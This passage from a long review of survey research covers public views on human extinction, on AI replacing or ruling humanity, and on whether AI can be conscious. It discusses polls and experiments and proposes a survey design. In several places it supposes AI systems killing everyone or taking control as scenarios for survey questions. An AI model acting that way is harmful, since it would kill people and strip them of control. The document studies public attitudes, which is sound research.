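The two histories are equally good on the total view because they contain the same total happiness. They also contain the same number of people, so average happiness can't explain the choice either. Ruling out both matters because Caviola and colleagues had found that people care about the total and the average. The poster attributes the preference to a wish for humanity to go on existing, in addition to any concern for people's welfare.

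Another possible explanation is that people are less sensitive to large populations than to long periods. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites Caviola and colleagues' finding that participants generally preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but that the preference for the larger group weakened as the numbers grew into the millions and billions. If a billion people don't seem much better than a million, while 300,000 years seem far better than 300, even people who care only about welfare will prefer the longer history.

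The two histories also differ in how many people are alive at the end, a billion in the shorter one and only a million in the longer one. Anyone who imagines the last generation dying in misery therefore has a reason to prefer the longer history, even if they accept the equivalence view. The longer history's 300,000 years also leave more time for science and art, which supporters of Sidgwick's "ideal goods" would value, though it isn't obvious that a million people could produce more in that time than a billion could in 300 years.

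The researchers planned a follow-up to test whether people find their own lives more meaningful when they know humanity will last. No full paper on either study appears to have come out, and the abstract doesn't include the number of participants or the strength of the preference. The study in the poster kept happiness equal, so it doesn't show how much happiness people would give up for a longer history. The philosopher James Fanciullo argues that anyone who values humanity's existence for its own sake will inevitably face trade-offs like this.

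### How likely people think extinction is

The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5% in both 2022 and 2024. The averages were much higher, at 20% and 15%, because some people gave very high numbers. The median in China was 15%, although the difference from the American sample was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China because they thought people there would worry less about technology and be more optimistic about the future. In all three surveys, about three-quarters of participants put the chance at 1% or more.

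These numbers look similar to specialists' estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts on catastrophic risks put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 1%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, cautioned that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

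The public's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

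The smaller number isn't necessarily what people really believe. Examples of very rare events may have pulled the answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up. Even the same wording can produce very different results. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes studies by Spencer Greenberg in which two samples, each of more than 200 people, gave median estimates of 1% and 0.00001% for the chance of extinction within 50 years.

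That survey's own sample of 395 Americans also gave a median estimate of 5% for 100 years. Of these participants, 20% typed 0 and only 4% gave a number between 0 and 1. A commenter on *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* suggested that someone who agrees with experts that an event has a one-in-a-million chance might still type 1%, because it feels like the bottom of the scale. Participants said they were fairly confident in their estimates, with a median of 65 out of 100, but 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

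Estimates are also inconsistent across surveys. Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction caused by AI alone by 2100, three times the American median that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from any cause. Asking about one vivid cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine. It seems safest to read "5%" as "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" and to put little weight on the agreement with experts.

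### First on its own, sixth on a list

In the 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Respondents thought the world spends about 2% of its income on this and should spend 11% (both medians).

The 2024 survey asked people to rank eight issues by how important it is for society to prioritise them, with 1 as the most important:

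| Issue | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

The contradiction probably arises because people can agree with a statement without choosing between priorities. Someone can agree that extinction should be the highest priority, and would perhaps agree a minute later that health care should be. A commenter on the 2018 survey suspected that people would want far more things "prioritized" than is realistically possible. When people have to rank problems, they must put some below others, and they favor the ones that are hurting people now.

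Different people answered the two questions, but many participants in the 2022 survey contradicted themselves. Researchers asked them how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the very highest priority. The median answer was 30%, and 71% of participants gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. By their own standard, extinction wasn't likely enough for preventing it to come first. But 63% of participants had agreed that it should come first, so at least 34% must have contradicted themselves.

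In China, the median required likelihood was 40%, and 64% of participants required a higher likelihood than they estimated. This comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because people who use "5%" and "30%" loosely are still expressing the view that extinction is not likely enough.

Extinction came sixth out of eight issues by average rank, but people were divided over where to place it. If they had ranked the issues at random, the standard deviation for each would have been about 2.3. For extinction it was 2.73, so people must have placed it near the top or near the bottom more often than chance would produce. Some put it ahead of nearly everything, and a larger number put it close to last.

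### What expected value would imply

Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark for these answers, multiplying the chance of each outcome by its value and adding up the results. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance means 2.4 billion. So the median American in the 2022 survey seems to think that 400 million expected deaths aren't enough to make a problem society's highest priority, which sounds absurd.

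It is less absurd when you consider what society can do about the risk. Suppose a government can spend the same money either on health care, which would save 10 million lives, or on preventing extinction, which would remove one-hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the second option saves 0.05 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 4 million lives in expectation, so health care is better. Preventing extinction is better only if the risk is above 12.5%.

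In this example, a required likelihood of 30% makes sense for someone who thinks the money would remove only about one part in 240 of the risk. That person could also consistently say that prevention is possible. 92% of respondents said humanity could do something to reduce the risk "at least slightly", and one part in 240 is a slight reduction. In the March 2023 study, 67% agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but the average answer was only 4.92 on a seven-point scale. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask how large a reduction people thought possible.

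If future lives count, the required likelihood falls from 30% to about 1 in 4 million, assuming Bostrom's 10^16 future lives and the same pessimism about what money can achieve. For this sort of reason, many experts think that extinction should be a top priority even if it is quite unlikely. The reasoning doesn't always require future lives, though. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), which reports on a study in the *Lancet*, quotes a description of the two threats as low in likelihood but capable of inflicting "an apocalypse on humanity".

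People's high thresholds could therefore result from counting mainly people alive today and doubting that prevention works, or from rejecting expected value altogether, and not necessarily from bad arithmetic. Coleman and colleagues note that some respectable theories of rational choice give extra weight to avoiding risk or taking precautions, though these theories would often make preventing extinction a higher priority.

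Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that people rarely prioritize long-term threats partly because both the threats and the solutions seem uncertain. Participants in the 2024 survey thought that governments could do the most to reduce the risk (5.78 on a seven-point scale), followed by companies (4.87), and that ordinary citizens could do the least (3.04). *Apocalypse now*, a UC Irvine School of Social Ecology account of Billet's research, reports that people who believed divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures.

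### Two attempts to change priorities

If people put extinction below health care because they think it isn't likely enough, lowering the likelihood they require should raise its priority. The January 2023 experiment tested this. Half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of 1 million and said how likely it would need to be to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The control group answered only the question about the world.

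When people thought about the city first, the median likelihood they required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. This is a modest drop given that the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who requires 20% for the city and cares equally about every life should require 0.0025% for the world.

Participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five other issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 among people who had considered the city, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

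The experiment is a weak test of Coleman and colleagues' conclusion, which may be right, that people don't mainly set priorities by comparing how likely they think extinction is with how likely it would need to be. The city question reduced the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate from 75% to 63%, so it changed the result of that comparison for only about one person in eight. If each of those people had raised the priority they gave extinction by a full point, the average would have risen by 0.12, which is almost exactly the rise observed. The sample was too small to distinguish a rise of that size from no effect.

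The city question may also have changed the numbers people gave without changing what they believed. Someone who had just answered 15% for a city might answer 10% for the whole world because they could see that it should be lower. They would have no reason to feel differently about hospitals.

In the March 2023 experiment, half of the 568 participants instead spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate the chance and the size of a harm and multiply them. In one example, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, so preparing for it was worthwhile. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told everyone in the training group to use the method in the rest of the survey.

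The training made no difference to the priority people gave extinction, which averaged −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. The median required likelihood was 20% with training and 22% without, a difference also well within chance. But the training lowered people's median estimate of how likely extinction is from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share who required a higher likelihood than they estimated rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

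Coleman and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. Participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction. They may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, so the lesson taught them nothing new. Or their priorities may be "relatively fixed", in the abstract's words, and hard to change by giving them reasons.

The drop in estimates is relevant to all three. Learning that small chances can matter may have made people more comfortable giving a small number. If they had then multiplied as instructed, they should have given extinction a lower priority, unless the training also made them take the stakes more seriously and the two effects cancelled out. That may have happened to some extent, but taking the stakes more seriously should also have lowered the required likelihood, which hardly changed. So the experiment suggests that people's priorities don't follow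 from the numbers they give. In the 2018 survey, too, people who thought extinction more likely wanted the government to give it only slightly more priority (a correlation of 0.18).

The two control groups give reason to doubt that people's priorities are fixed. Both groups were Americans from the Prolific panel, and they weighed extinction against the same five issues on the same scale. The January group leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54), while the March group leaned towards the other issues (−0.68). This gap of 1.22 points is about twelve times the effect of the city question. Unless one of the printed figures has the wrong sign, some difference between the two studies changed people's priorities a great deal.

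The order of the questions may explain the difference. The January participants read about a risk that would kill everyone and set their priorities before estimating how likely extinction was. The March participants estimated the likelihood first. Perhaps people give extinction a lower priority once they have thought about how unlikely it is, which would mean that likelihood affects priorities after all. An inexpensive experiment that randomly changed the order could settle this. The 183 Americans in the 2019 paper by Schubert and colleagues, who leaned towards funding extinction prevention over education and health care, also answered without any ranking.

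### Who answered, and when

The American participants all came from Prolific and the Chinese ones from Lucid, both online platforms. Neither sample is representative of its country. The Chinese sample is especially weak, with only 143 people, 38% of them women, and an average age of 35. The researchers had the questions professionally translated into Mandarin, but they asked the Chinese participants about extinction "this century" and the Americans in 2022 about "the next 100 years". The Chinese question covered a shorter period, which makes the higher Chinese median a little more surprising.

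These data all date from July 2022 to March 2024, and only the last survey took place after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023. The median American estimate of the risk was 5% in both the first survey and the last, but 12% among the untrained participants in March 2023. It may have risen since the last survey. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, though the share of conservatives barely changed.

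ORI, an American research institute, plans to gather better evidence through nationally representative surveys on extinction and other global catastrophes. The surveys are part of *The End of the World*, a project that runs from May 2025 to April 2028. The researchers want to know what people would give up to prevent extinction, including progress on basic needs, and say some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. They also plan focus groups and cognitive interviews, in which researchers typically ask people how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. These interviews could help show what people mean when they put the risk at 5% or say that the end of humanity would be neither good nor bad.

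## What surveys show about AI taking humanity's place

No representative survey appears to have asked whether it would be good, bad or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Pollsters have asked how worried people are that AI will end the human race, how likely they think it is, and who should control powerful AI systems. Psychologists have asked how bad human extinction would be, but only in scenarios where nothing replaces humanity.

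### Questions that come close

The survey that comes closest to addressing AI taking humanity's place is probably an online one that accompanied Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (2017) covers the first 14,866 people who took it. They said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of twelve futures from the book they preferred. In one of these futures, AI systems replace humans but give us a graceful exit, so that we come to see them as worthy descendants, and in another they get rid of us.

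Choosing the first of these futures would mean favouring peaceful replacement. But people who chose another future might also have found peaceful replacement acceptable, since they only had to pick a favourite. The participants were also volunteers, and many presumably found the survey through the book, so their votes would be weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

The economist Robin Hanson has run informal polls on the long-run future. In one set, people ranked 16 scenarios for human culture by how likely, how desirable and how easy to influence they were. *Cultural Scenario Probabilities* describes 22 further polls that asked for probabilities, some of them about AI. The two sets gave quite different results, which Hanson thought cast doubt on both.

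*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's full report on a poll of 2,000 American adults, found that 65% considered the risk that AI would "replace human decision-making" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Almost the same share, 66%, said so of the "potential extinction of humanity". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, announced in a heading of *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* that Americans cite "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. The poll listed no other risk of replacement, so it doesn't show how people view AI taking humanity's place.

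Another 23% called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Between 20% and 25% gave the same answer about every risk in the survey, including mass unemployment and automated weapons, so this figure doesn't show that nearly a quarter of Americans are indifferent to extinction. Some of these people probably reject all arguments against AI, and others may have been confused by a scale on which "very good" described a reason *not* to do something. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but could never happen might also call it a bad reason. Among people who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who knew least. The second group also saw less merit in most of AI's benefits, so many of them may have had no firm opinion.

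In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred a statement in which AI "serves people, and does not replace them", and 10% preferred the alternative. The first statement also included human oversight, strong privacy rights, protection for children and legal accountability for companies. The alternative called for fast progress and light rules, and didn't propose replacing anyone. *New Poll* concludes that voters reject an AI race "focused on human replacement", but a voter could easily have chosen the first statement for its privacy rights, or because "replace" made them think of their job.

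In an older national survey, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) asked Americans about the likely effects of machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. According to a list of surveys kept by the research group AI Impacts, 12% chose the most negative answer, "extremely bad (including human extinction)". The researchers assumed that extinction would be bad, so anyone who expected AI to replace humanity and was glad about it had no answer that fitted.

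Polls about concern don't show whether people would accept AI taking humanity's place. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Most of them presumably think the end of humanity would be bad. But a successionist could be just as concerned, since an AI that killed everyone and then made paperclips would not be a worthy successor.

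Concern also depends on more than how bad and how likely an outcome seems. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The age groups differed more in their concern than in how likely they thought extinction was. Younger people may find extinction worse, or they may just expect to be alive when it happens.

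### A future run by AI

Better evidence exists on the related question of whether people want AI to be in charge. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country's adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
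| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo argues that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right" as well as AI gone wrong. If so, avoiding extinction would not be enough to give people a future they want. Teslo adds that an AI developer who puts the risk of extinction at 10% is asking everyone to take that risk for something most of them would turn down.

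Other polls also find large majorities for human control. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control and 11% preferred to give it more independence. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. It also found that 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Not all of these questions were neutral. In one, the AI Policy Institute told voters that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it, then asked whether they agreed. In response, 84% agreed, but some may have accepted one part of the statement more readily than the other.

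The button result is less certain because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Both findings could be right if people choose to stop AI only when the alternative is to let it continue unchanged. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety measures.

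People's views of a possible future also depend heavily on how it is described. In the Blue Rose poll, only 20% welcomed a world without work. In *My hobby*, nablatheta, a blogger who pays a polling company to ask Americans strange questions, got a very different answer to a friendlier version. In that version, robots do whatever people don't want to do, and everyone can live well while working on what they like for as long as they like. 51% thought the world would be better that way, and 25% were opposed. People might similarly dislike "AI replaces humanity" much more than "humanity's artificial children carry on its work", though both could describe the same event.

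Distrust of unfamiliar futures can explain only part of the opposition to superintelligent AI. Strange but harmless futures seem to leave many people undecided. Only 39% of nablatheta's respondents thought it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much as they do now, after inflation, while 19% thought it would be bad and 42% took neither side. By comparison, 75% called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% called it a good one.

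### Being ruled and being replaced

Rule by AI and replacement by AI are different outcomes, and someone can object to either without objecting to the other. In a handover, AI systems rule but humans survive. Replacement could happen while people were still fully in charge, for example if each generation had fewer children and the last one left its property to AI systems.

The 67% who view an AI-run future negatively could include a very independent person who would hate living under an AI government but cares little about who comes after them. They could exclude someone who would accept an AI government because it kept humans alive and safe, but would be horrified by a world without people.

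We suspect that most people who object to AI rule would object more strongly to replacement, since few people would rather die out than lose control. But one major objection to AI rule, that billions of people might live without freedom and resent it, doesn't apply to replacement, because no humans would be left. For someone who holds the equivalence view, a peaceful replacement could therefore be less objectionable than AI rule.

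Surveys of specialists also combine the two outcomes in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. A researcher who expected AI to rule over a thriving human population could have given the same probability as one who expected everyone to die.

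### What attitudes to extinction imply about replacement

Most people who answer the plain version of Parfit's question don't find extinction uniquely bad, but they might still mind a lot if AI took our place. They may have been thinking mainly of the deaths, and most participants ranked everyone dying as the worst outcome.

Calling extinction bad also doesn't show that someone opposes replacement, since successionists can call it bad too. Faggella, for example, would presumably think it a catastrophe if consciousness disappeared along with us.

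The few people who call extinction good do not necessarily support replacement by AI either. Someone who wants humans gone to protect forests and rivers has little reason to welcome an AI civilization that needs land, energy and water. We therefore can't use the share of people who call extinction good or bad to infer even a minimum or maximum level of support for AI successors.

To see what the extinction studies do imply, it helps to divide the badness of extinction into three parts:

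- *D* is the death and suffering involved in going extinct.
- *F* is the loss of future lives and achievements of a kind that AI systems could also have.
- *H* is the loss of humans in particular, which no AI successor could make up for.

The badness of extinction without successors is then *D* + *F* + *H*. If AI successors make up for a share *s* of the lost future, the badness of violent replacement is *D* + (1 − *s*)*F* + *H*. In a peaceful replacement, *D* is close to zero, so the badness is about (1 − *s*)*F* + *H*.

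Successors who made up for all of the lost future (*s* = 1) would not reduce *D*. If AI systems killed everyone, 8 billion people would be dead, and that is enough reason to reject violent replacement whatever one thinks about *F* and *H*. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to claim that the successors' future would be so much better than ours (*s* well above 1) that it outweighs the killing. Some versions of the total view imply this, but most people don't think it is permissible to kill someone to create someone happier, and even Shiller rules out force.

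People might object to AI replacing humanity even if it happened peacefully and nobody was killed. In the sterilization version of Parfit's question, where nobody dies, more people found extinction uniquely bad than in the control version, though the American result was less certain. Some people seem to pay more attention to the end of the species when they don't have billions of deaths to think about.

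We don't know whether these people minded losing future happiness or knowledge (*F*) or minded that there would be no more humans (*H*). Good enough AI successors might make up for the first loss, but nothing an AI could do would make up for the second. The utopia version has the same ambiguity.

Other results give hints in both directions. Americans strongly supported the loss of all human progress as a reason for thinking extinction bad, and AI successors might well preserve that progress. On the other hand, the zebra version suggests that a species can matter for its own sake. Zebras leave no science or art behind, but participants were more likely to find their extinction uniquely bad than ours. Few of them would presumably feel better about it if someone filled the savannah with convincing robots. (They may have been thinking of the zebras who would never be born, however, in which case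 this is partly evidence about *F*.)

The preference for a longer-lasting humanity over a larger one is just as hard to interpret. People who simply want civilization to last as long as possible might let AI systems continue it, but people who want it to remain human would not.

### The missing experiment

A randomized experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would tell each participant about one way for humanity to end. The end would be either violent or peaceful, and afterwards civilization would be carried on by conscious AIs, by AIs that aren't conscious, or by nobody, which makes six versions.

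Different values predict different patterns of answers:

| What someone cares about | Do successors make the end of humanity less bad? | Does it matter whether they are conscious? | Is a peaceful replacement still a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only death and suffering | No | No | No |
| Future happiness | Yes, if their lives are good | Yes | Not if their lives are as good as ours would have been |
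| Knowledge and achievement | Yes | Perhaps not | Not if they achieve as much |
| Humans in particular | No | No | Yes |

AI successors would not change how bad extinction seems to someone who cares only about deaths or to someone who cares only about humans. But only the second person would object to peaceful replacement, so researchers could not distinguish the two views with an experiment that described only violent endings. If the experiment never mentioned consciousness, they also could not tell whether participants valued the successors' happiness or their achievements.

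Many people will care about several of these things at once, so the researchers should publish the full spread of answers as well as the averages. An average near the middle of the scale could mean that everyone was mildly uneasy, or half the participants were delighted and half horrified.

Both versions would need the same cause of extinction. If an asteroid killed everyone in the version without successors and AI systems did so in the version with them, people might judge the second outcome worse because it involves murder, even if they thought successors valuable. AI systems could instead kill everyone in both versions, then shut down in one and build a civilization in the other. A further version, in which an asteroid kills everyone and blameless AI systems carry on, would show how much people mind the killers inheriting the world.

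In the peaceful versions, AI successors could look after the last generation in old age, so even someone who cares only about suffering would have a reason to prefer the version with successors. The version without successors should therefore include simple machines that look after the last humans and then switch off. Both versions should also make clear that nobody was pressured to remain childless, because participants might otherwise object to coercion rather than to replacement.

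"Would this be acceptable?" is too vague to be a survey's main question, because someone might prefer AI successors to an empty world but not to a continued human future. Surveys should ask participants to make each comparison separately and to rate the outcome on a scale from bad to good. Questions about how likely replacement is and what governments should do about it could come afterwards, so that they don't influence these answers.

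*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers some evidence on whether people would accept the premise that an AI is conscious, or that it isn't. Researchers asked members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. About nine in ten gave an opinion on the question that followed. The average answer differed by almost a point on a five-point scale depending on what the text said about safeguards, so many of them must have taken in the details.

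nablatheta had less luck with a stipulation. Two-thirds of respondents said they would choose to live forever in perfect health, and those who declined often worried about overpopulation or inequality. Telling people that these problems had been solved barely changed the results. Participants who read that the successors are conscious, happy and kind might similarly answer as if the text had said only "robots". The researchers should ask them afterwards whether they believed that the AI systems felt anything. They should still count the answers of people who didn't.

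None of this would need an unusually large budget. If 40% of people found one outcome acceptable and 50% found another acceptable, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 390 people in each group. Six groups of that size would total about 2,300 people, not many more than Blue Rose surveyed. Researchers would need about twice as many people in each group to detect a 10-point difference between two effects, for example to test whether making the successors conscious mattered more after a peaceful ending than after a violent one.

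## Whether people think an AI could have moral standing

People could reject AI successors for two different reasons. Some doubt that an AI can feel anything, so they would see a world of machines as empty. Others might accept that AI systems feel as much as we do and still object to being replaced by them, because they aren't human. Both groups would answer "no" to a survey question about replacement, but only the first would have a reason to change their answer if they became convinced that an AI was conscious.

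Doubting that something has experiences usually means doubting that it has moral standing too. If nothing feels good or bad to a chess program, it is hard to see what interests it could have that matter for its own sake. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites a growing body of psychological research in which laypeople's judgments of moral status also depend strongly on whether they think something has experiences.

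### Can an AI feel anything?

Many Americans are unsure whether an AI could be sentient, meaning that it could have feelings such as pleasure and pain. The best evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run since 2021 by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that one in five US adults in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) puts the share at 17% in late 2024, when 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure.

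Only a quarter ruled it out, then, but people become much more sceptical when they have to judge a particular machine. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which a total of 3,455 people imagined meeting future AI systems, the most advanced of which behaved, looked and functioned just like humans. On average, participants rated even these about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. But they disagreed a lot, with many giving the advanced systems very low ratings and others giving very high ones.

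Ratings rose when experts said the AI was conscious, when participants formed an emotional connection with it, when it had a body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most when the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories, which is close to Minsky's proposal to replace the brain part by part. People may therefore find it easier to believe that a successor has a mind if it used to be human than if a company built it from scratch.

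Clara Colombatto describes the public very differently, saying in a University of Waterloo article that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Both descriptions could be right if the researchers are counting different things. Someone who rates ChatGPT at 5 out of 100 attributes some consciousness to it, but might well answer "no" or "not sure" when asked whether it is sentient.

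### Six experiments with perfectly humanlike robots

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a robot no longer falls short of humans in any observable way. In most of the experiments, participants saw the same picture of a real person, but the researchers told some that it showed a human and others that it showed an advanced robot. Any difference in their answers must therefore come from the description.

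The table gives the main comparison in each study. Ratings run from 0 to 10, except in the last study, which uses 0 to 100. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between two averages relative to how much individual answers vary. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Average ratings | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with a human or a humanlike robot | 7.01 and 5.67 | 0.54 |
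| 2 | 301 | Consciousness and soul of a human or robot pharmacy worker | 8.60 and 1.68 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 201 | Consciousness, soul, empathy and sense of meaning of a human or robot shop worker | 7.01 and 1.72 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 200 | Comfort in a shop with robot staff, after a video arguing that robots can or can't have conscious minds | 5.11 and 3.88 | about 0.45 |
| 5 | 610 | Opinion of the service from a human or robot shop worker | 6.44 and 5.67 | 0.30 |
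| 6 | 519 | Moral concern for ordinary humanlike robots or ones that die in radioactive mines | 51.14 and 35.32 | 0.57 |

The effects on perceived consciousness are very large. With a *d* of 2.95, a random person who saw the human would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the robot about 98% of the time. The effects on comfort and service are smaller and less consistent. Participants in the second study felt far more comfortable shopping with a human pharmacy worker (9.11 against 5.35), but the difference in the fifth study was modest. Participants preferred a perfectly humanlike robot to today's imperfect ones.

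The third study asked why. Participants also rated how far the worker was a living, biological being, and gave the robot 0.95. People who saw the worker as less biological also tended to see less of a mind in it, and people who saw less of a mind expected worse service. Once the researchers took both beliefs into account, the difference between human and robot service disappeared. This fits the idea that people reason from "not alive" to "no mind" to "worse service", although the researchers measured these beliefs and didn't change them, so the reasoning could also run the other way. (The human got only 7.62 for being a living being, so some participants may have been suspicious or inattentive.)

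In the fifth study, one group rated the worker believing she was human, then rated her again after learning she was a robot. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, about the same as those of people who had known from the start.

### Prejudice, or a reasonable belief about biology?

De Freitas and colleagues call this pattern speciesism and argue that people deny robots humanlike qualities when it suits them. That label is fair if participants had no good reason to think the robots lacked minds, but the descriptions gave them little reason to think the robots had minds.

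In the third study, for instance, participants read that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". The text explained that the robots would look and move like humans, pass as human in long conversations and do everything that human employees do at work. Participants weren't told that the robots felt anything, so they could believe the whole description and still rate the robot's consciousness at zero.

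The researchers also chose qualities that are hard to check. They first asked 98 people how tangible various traits were, then focused on ones people considered intangible, such as consciousness, empathy and having a soul. Even perfect behaviour can't settle whether a robot has these traits. A religious participant might also think that God gives souls only to humans, whatever robots can do. The second study averaged ratings of soul and consciousness, so a low score is hard to interpret.

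There is a respectable argument for the participants' view. Each of us knows from our own case that a living human brain can produce experience. Other people have the same kind of brain, which is an excellent reason to think they are conscious too. Humanlike behavior alone is a weaker reason to think a robot is conscious, especially if engineers trained it to imitate people. The argument could be wrong, but it isn't like a racist's denial that other people feel pain, because those people have the same kind of brain as the racist.

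The fifth study does not show whether people rate robots lower out of prejudice or because they believe robots feel nothing. Two days before the experiment, participants answered questions about speciesism towards robots. The 65% with higher scores rated robots 1.27 points worse than humans, while the rest showed no significant difference. However, two of the statements were that robots will always count for less than humans morally and that trading robots like possessions should always be acceptable. Someone with no prejudice would agree with both if they were sure that robots feel nothing.

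The last study gives better evidence of bias. Participants watched an AI-generated video in which a humanlike robot introduced itself. Some then read that people send such robots into radioactive mines, where they die early. Others read that the robots wear out naturally, and a third group read nothing about death. Those who read about the mines were less inclined to think that the robots could understand being harmed (40 out of 100, compared with 47 and 49 in the other groups). A dangerous job is no evidence about what a robot can understand. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people think less of the robot's mind so that they can feel better about using the robot, as many do with animals they eat.

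Another possible explanation is that people who read that society sends robots to their deaths inferred that somebody had established that the robots don't suffer. The effect is also small (*d* of 0.25 to 0.30), and by the researchers' own analysis, doubts about the robots' understanding account for only a quarter to a third of the fall in moral concern.

Motivated denial is probably real, but its effect is tiny compared with that of learning that something is a robot. The experiments show that people connect having a mind with being alive, but not that this connection is a prejudice.

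The experiments may also exaggerate how sceptical the public is, because all the participants came from Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the 2024 AIMS survey to a nationally representative sample and to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, and the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI than the national sample, and only 11% of them thought sentient AI already existed. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gaps, so researchers can't correct for the gaps simply by adjusting for those factors.

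### More concern for AI, and more support for banning it

AIMS also asks what people want done about sentient AI. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 38% supported giving them legal rights. A larger share wanted nobody to build them at all:

| Date | Participants | Support a global ban on developing sentient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| Spring 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
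| Mid-2023 (supplement) | 1,099 | 69% |
| Late 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

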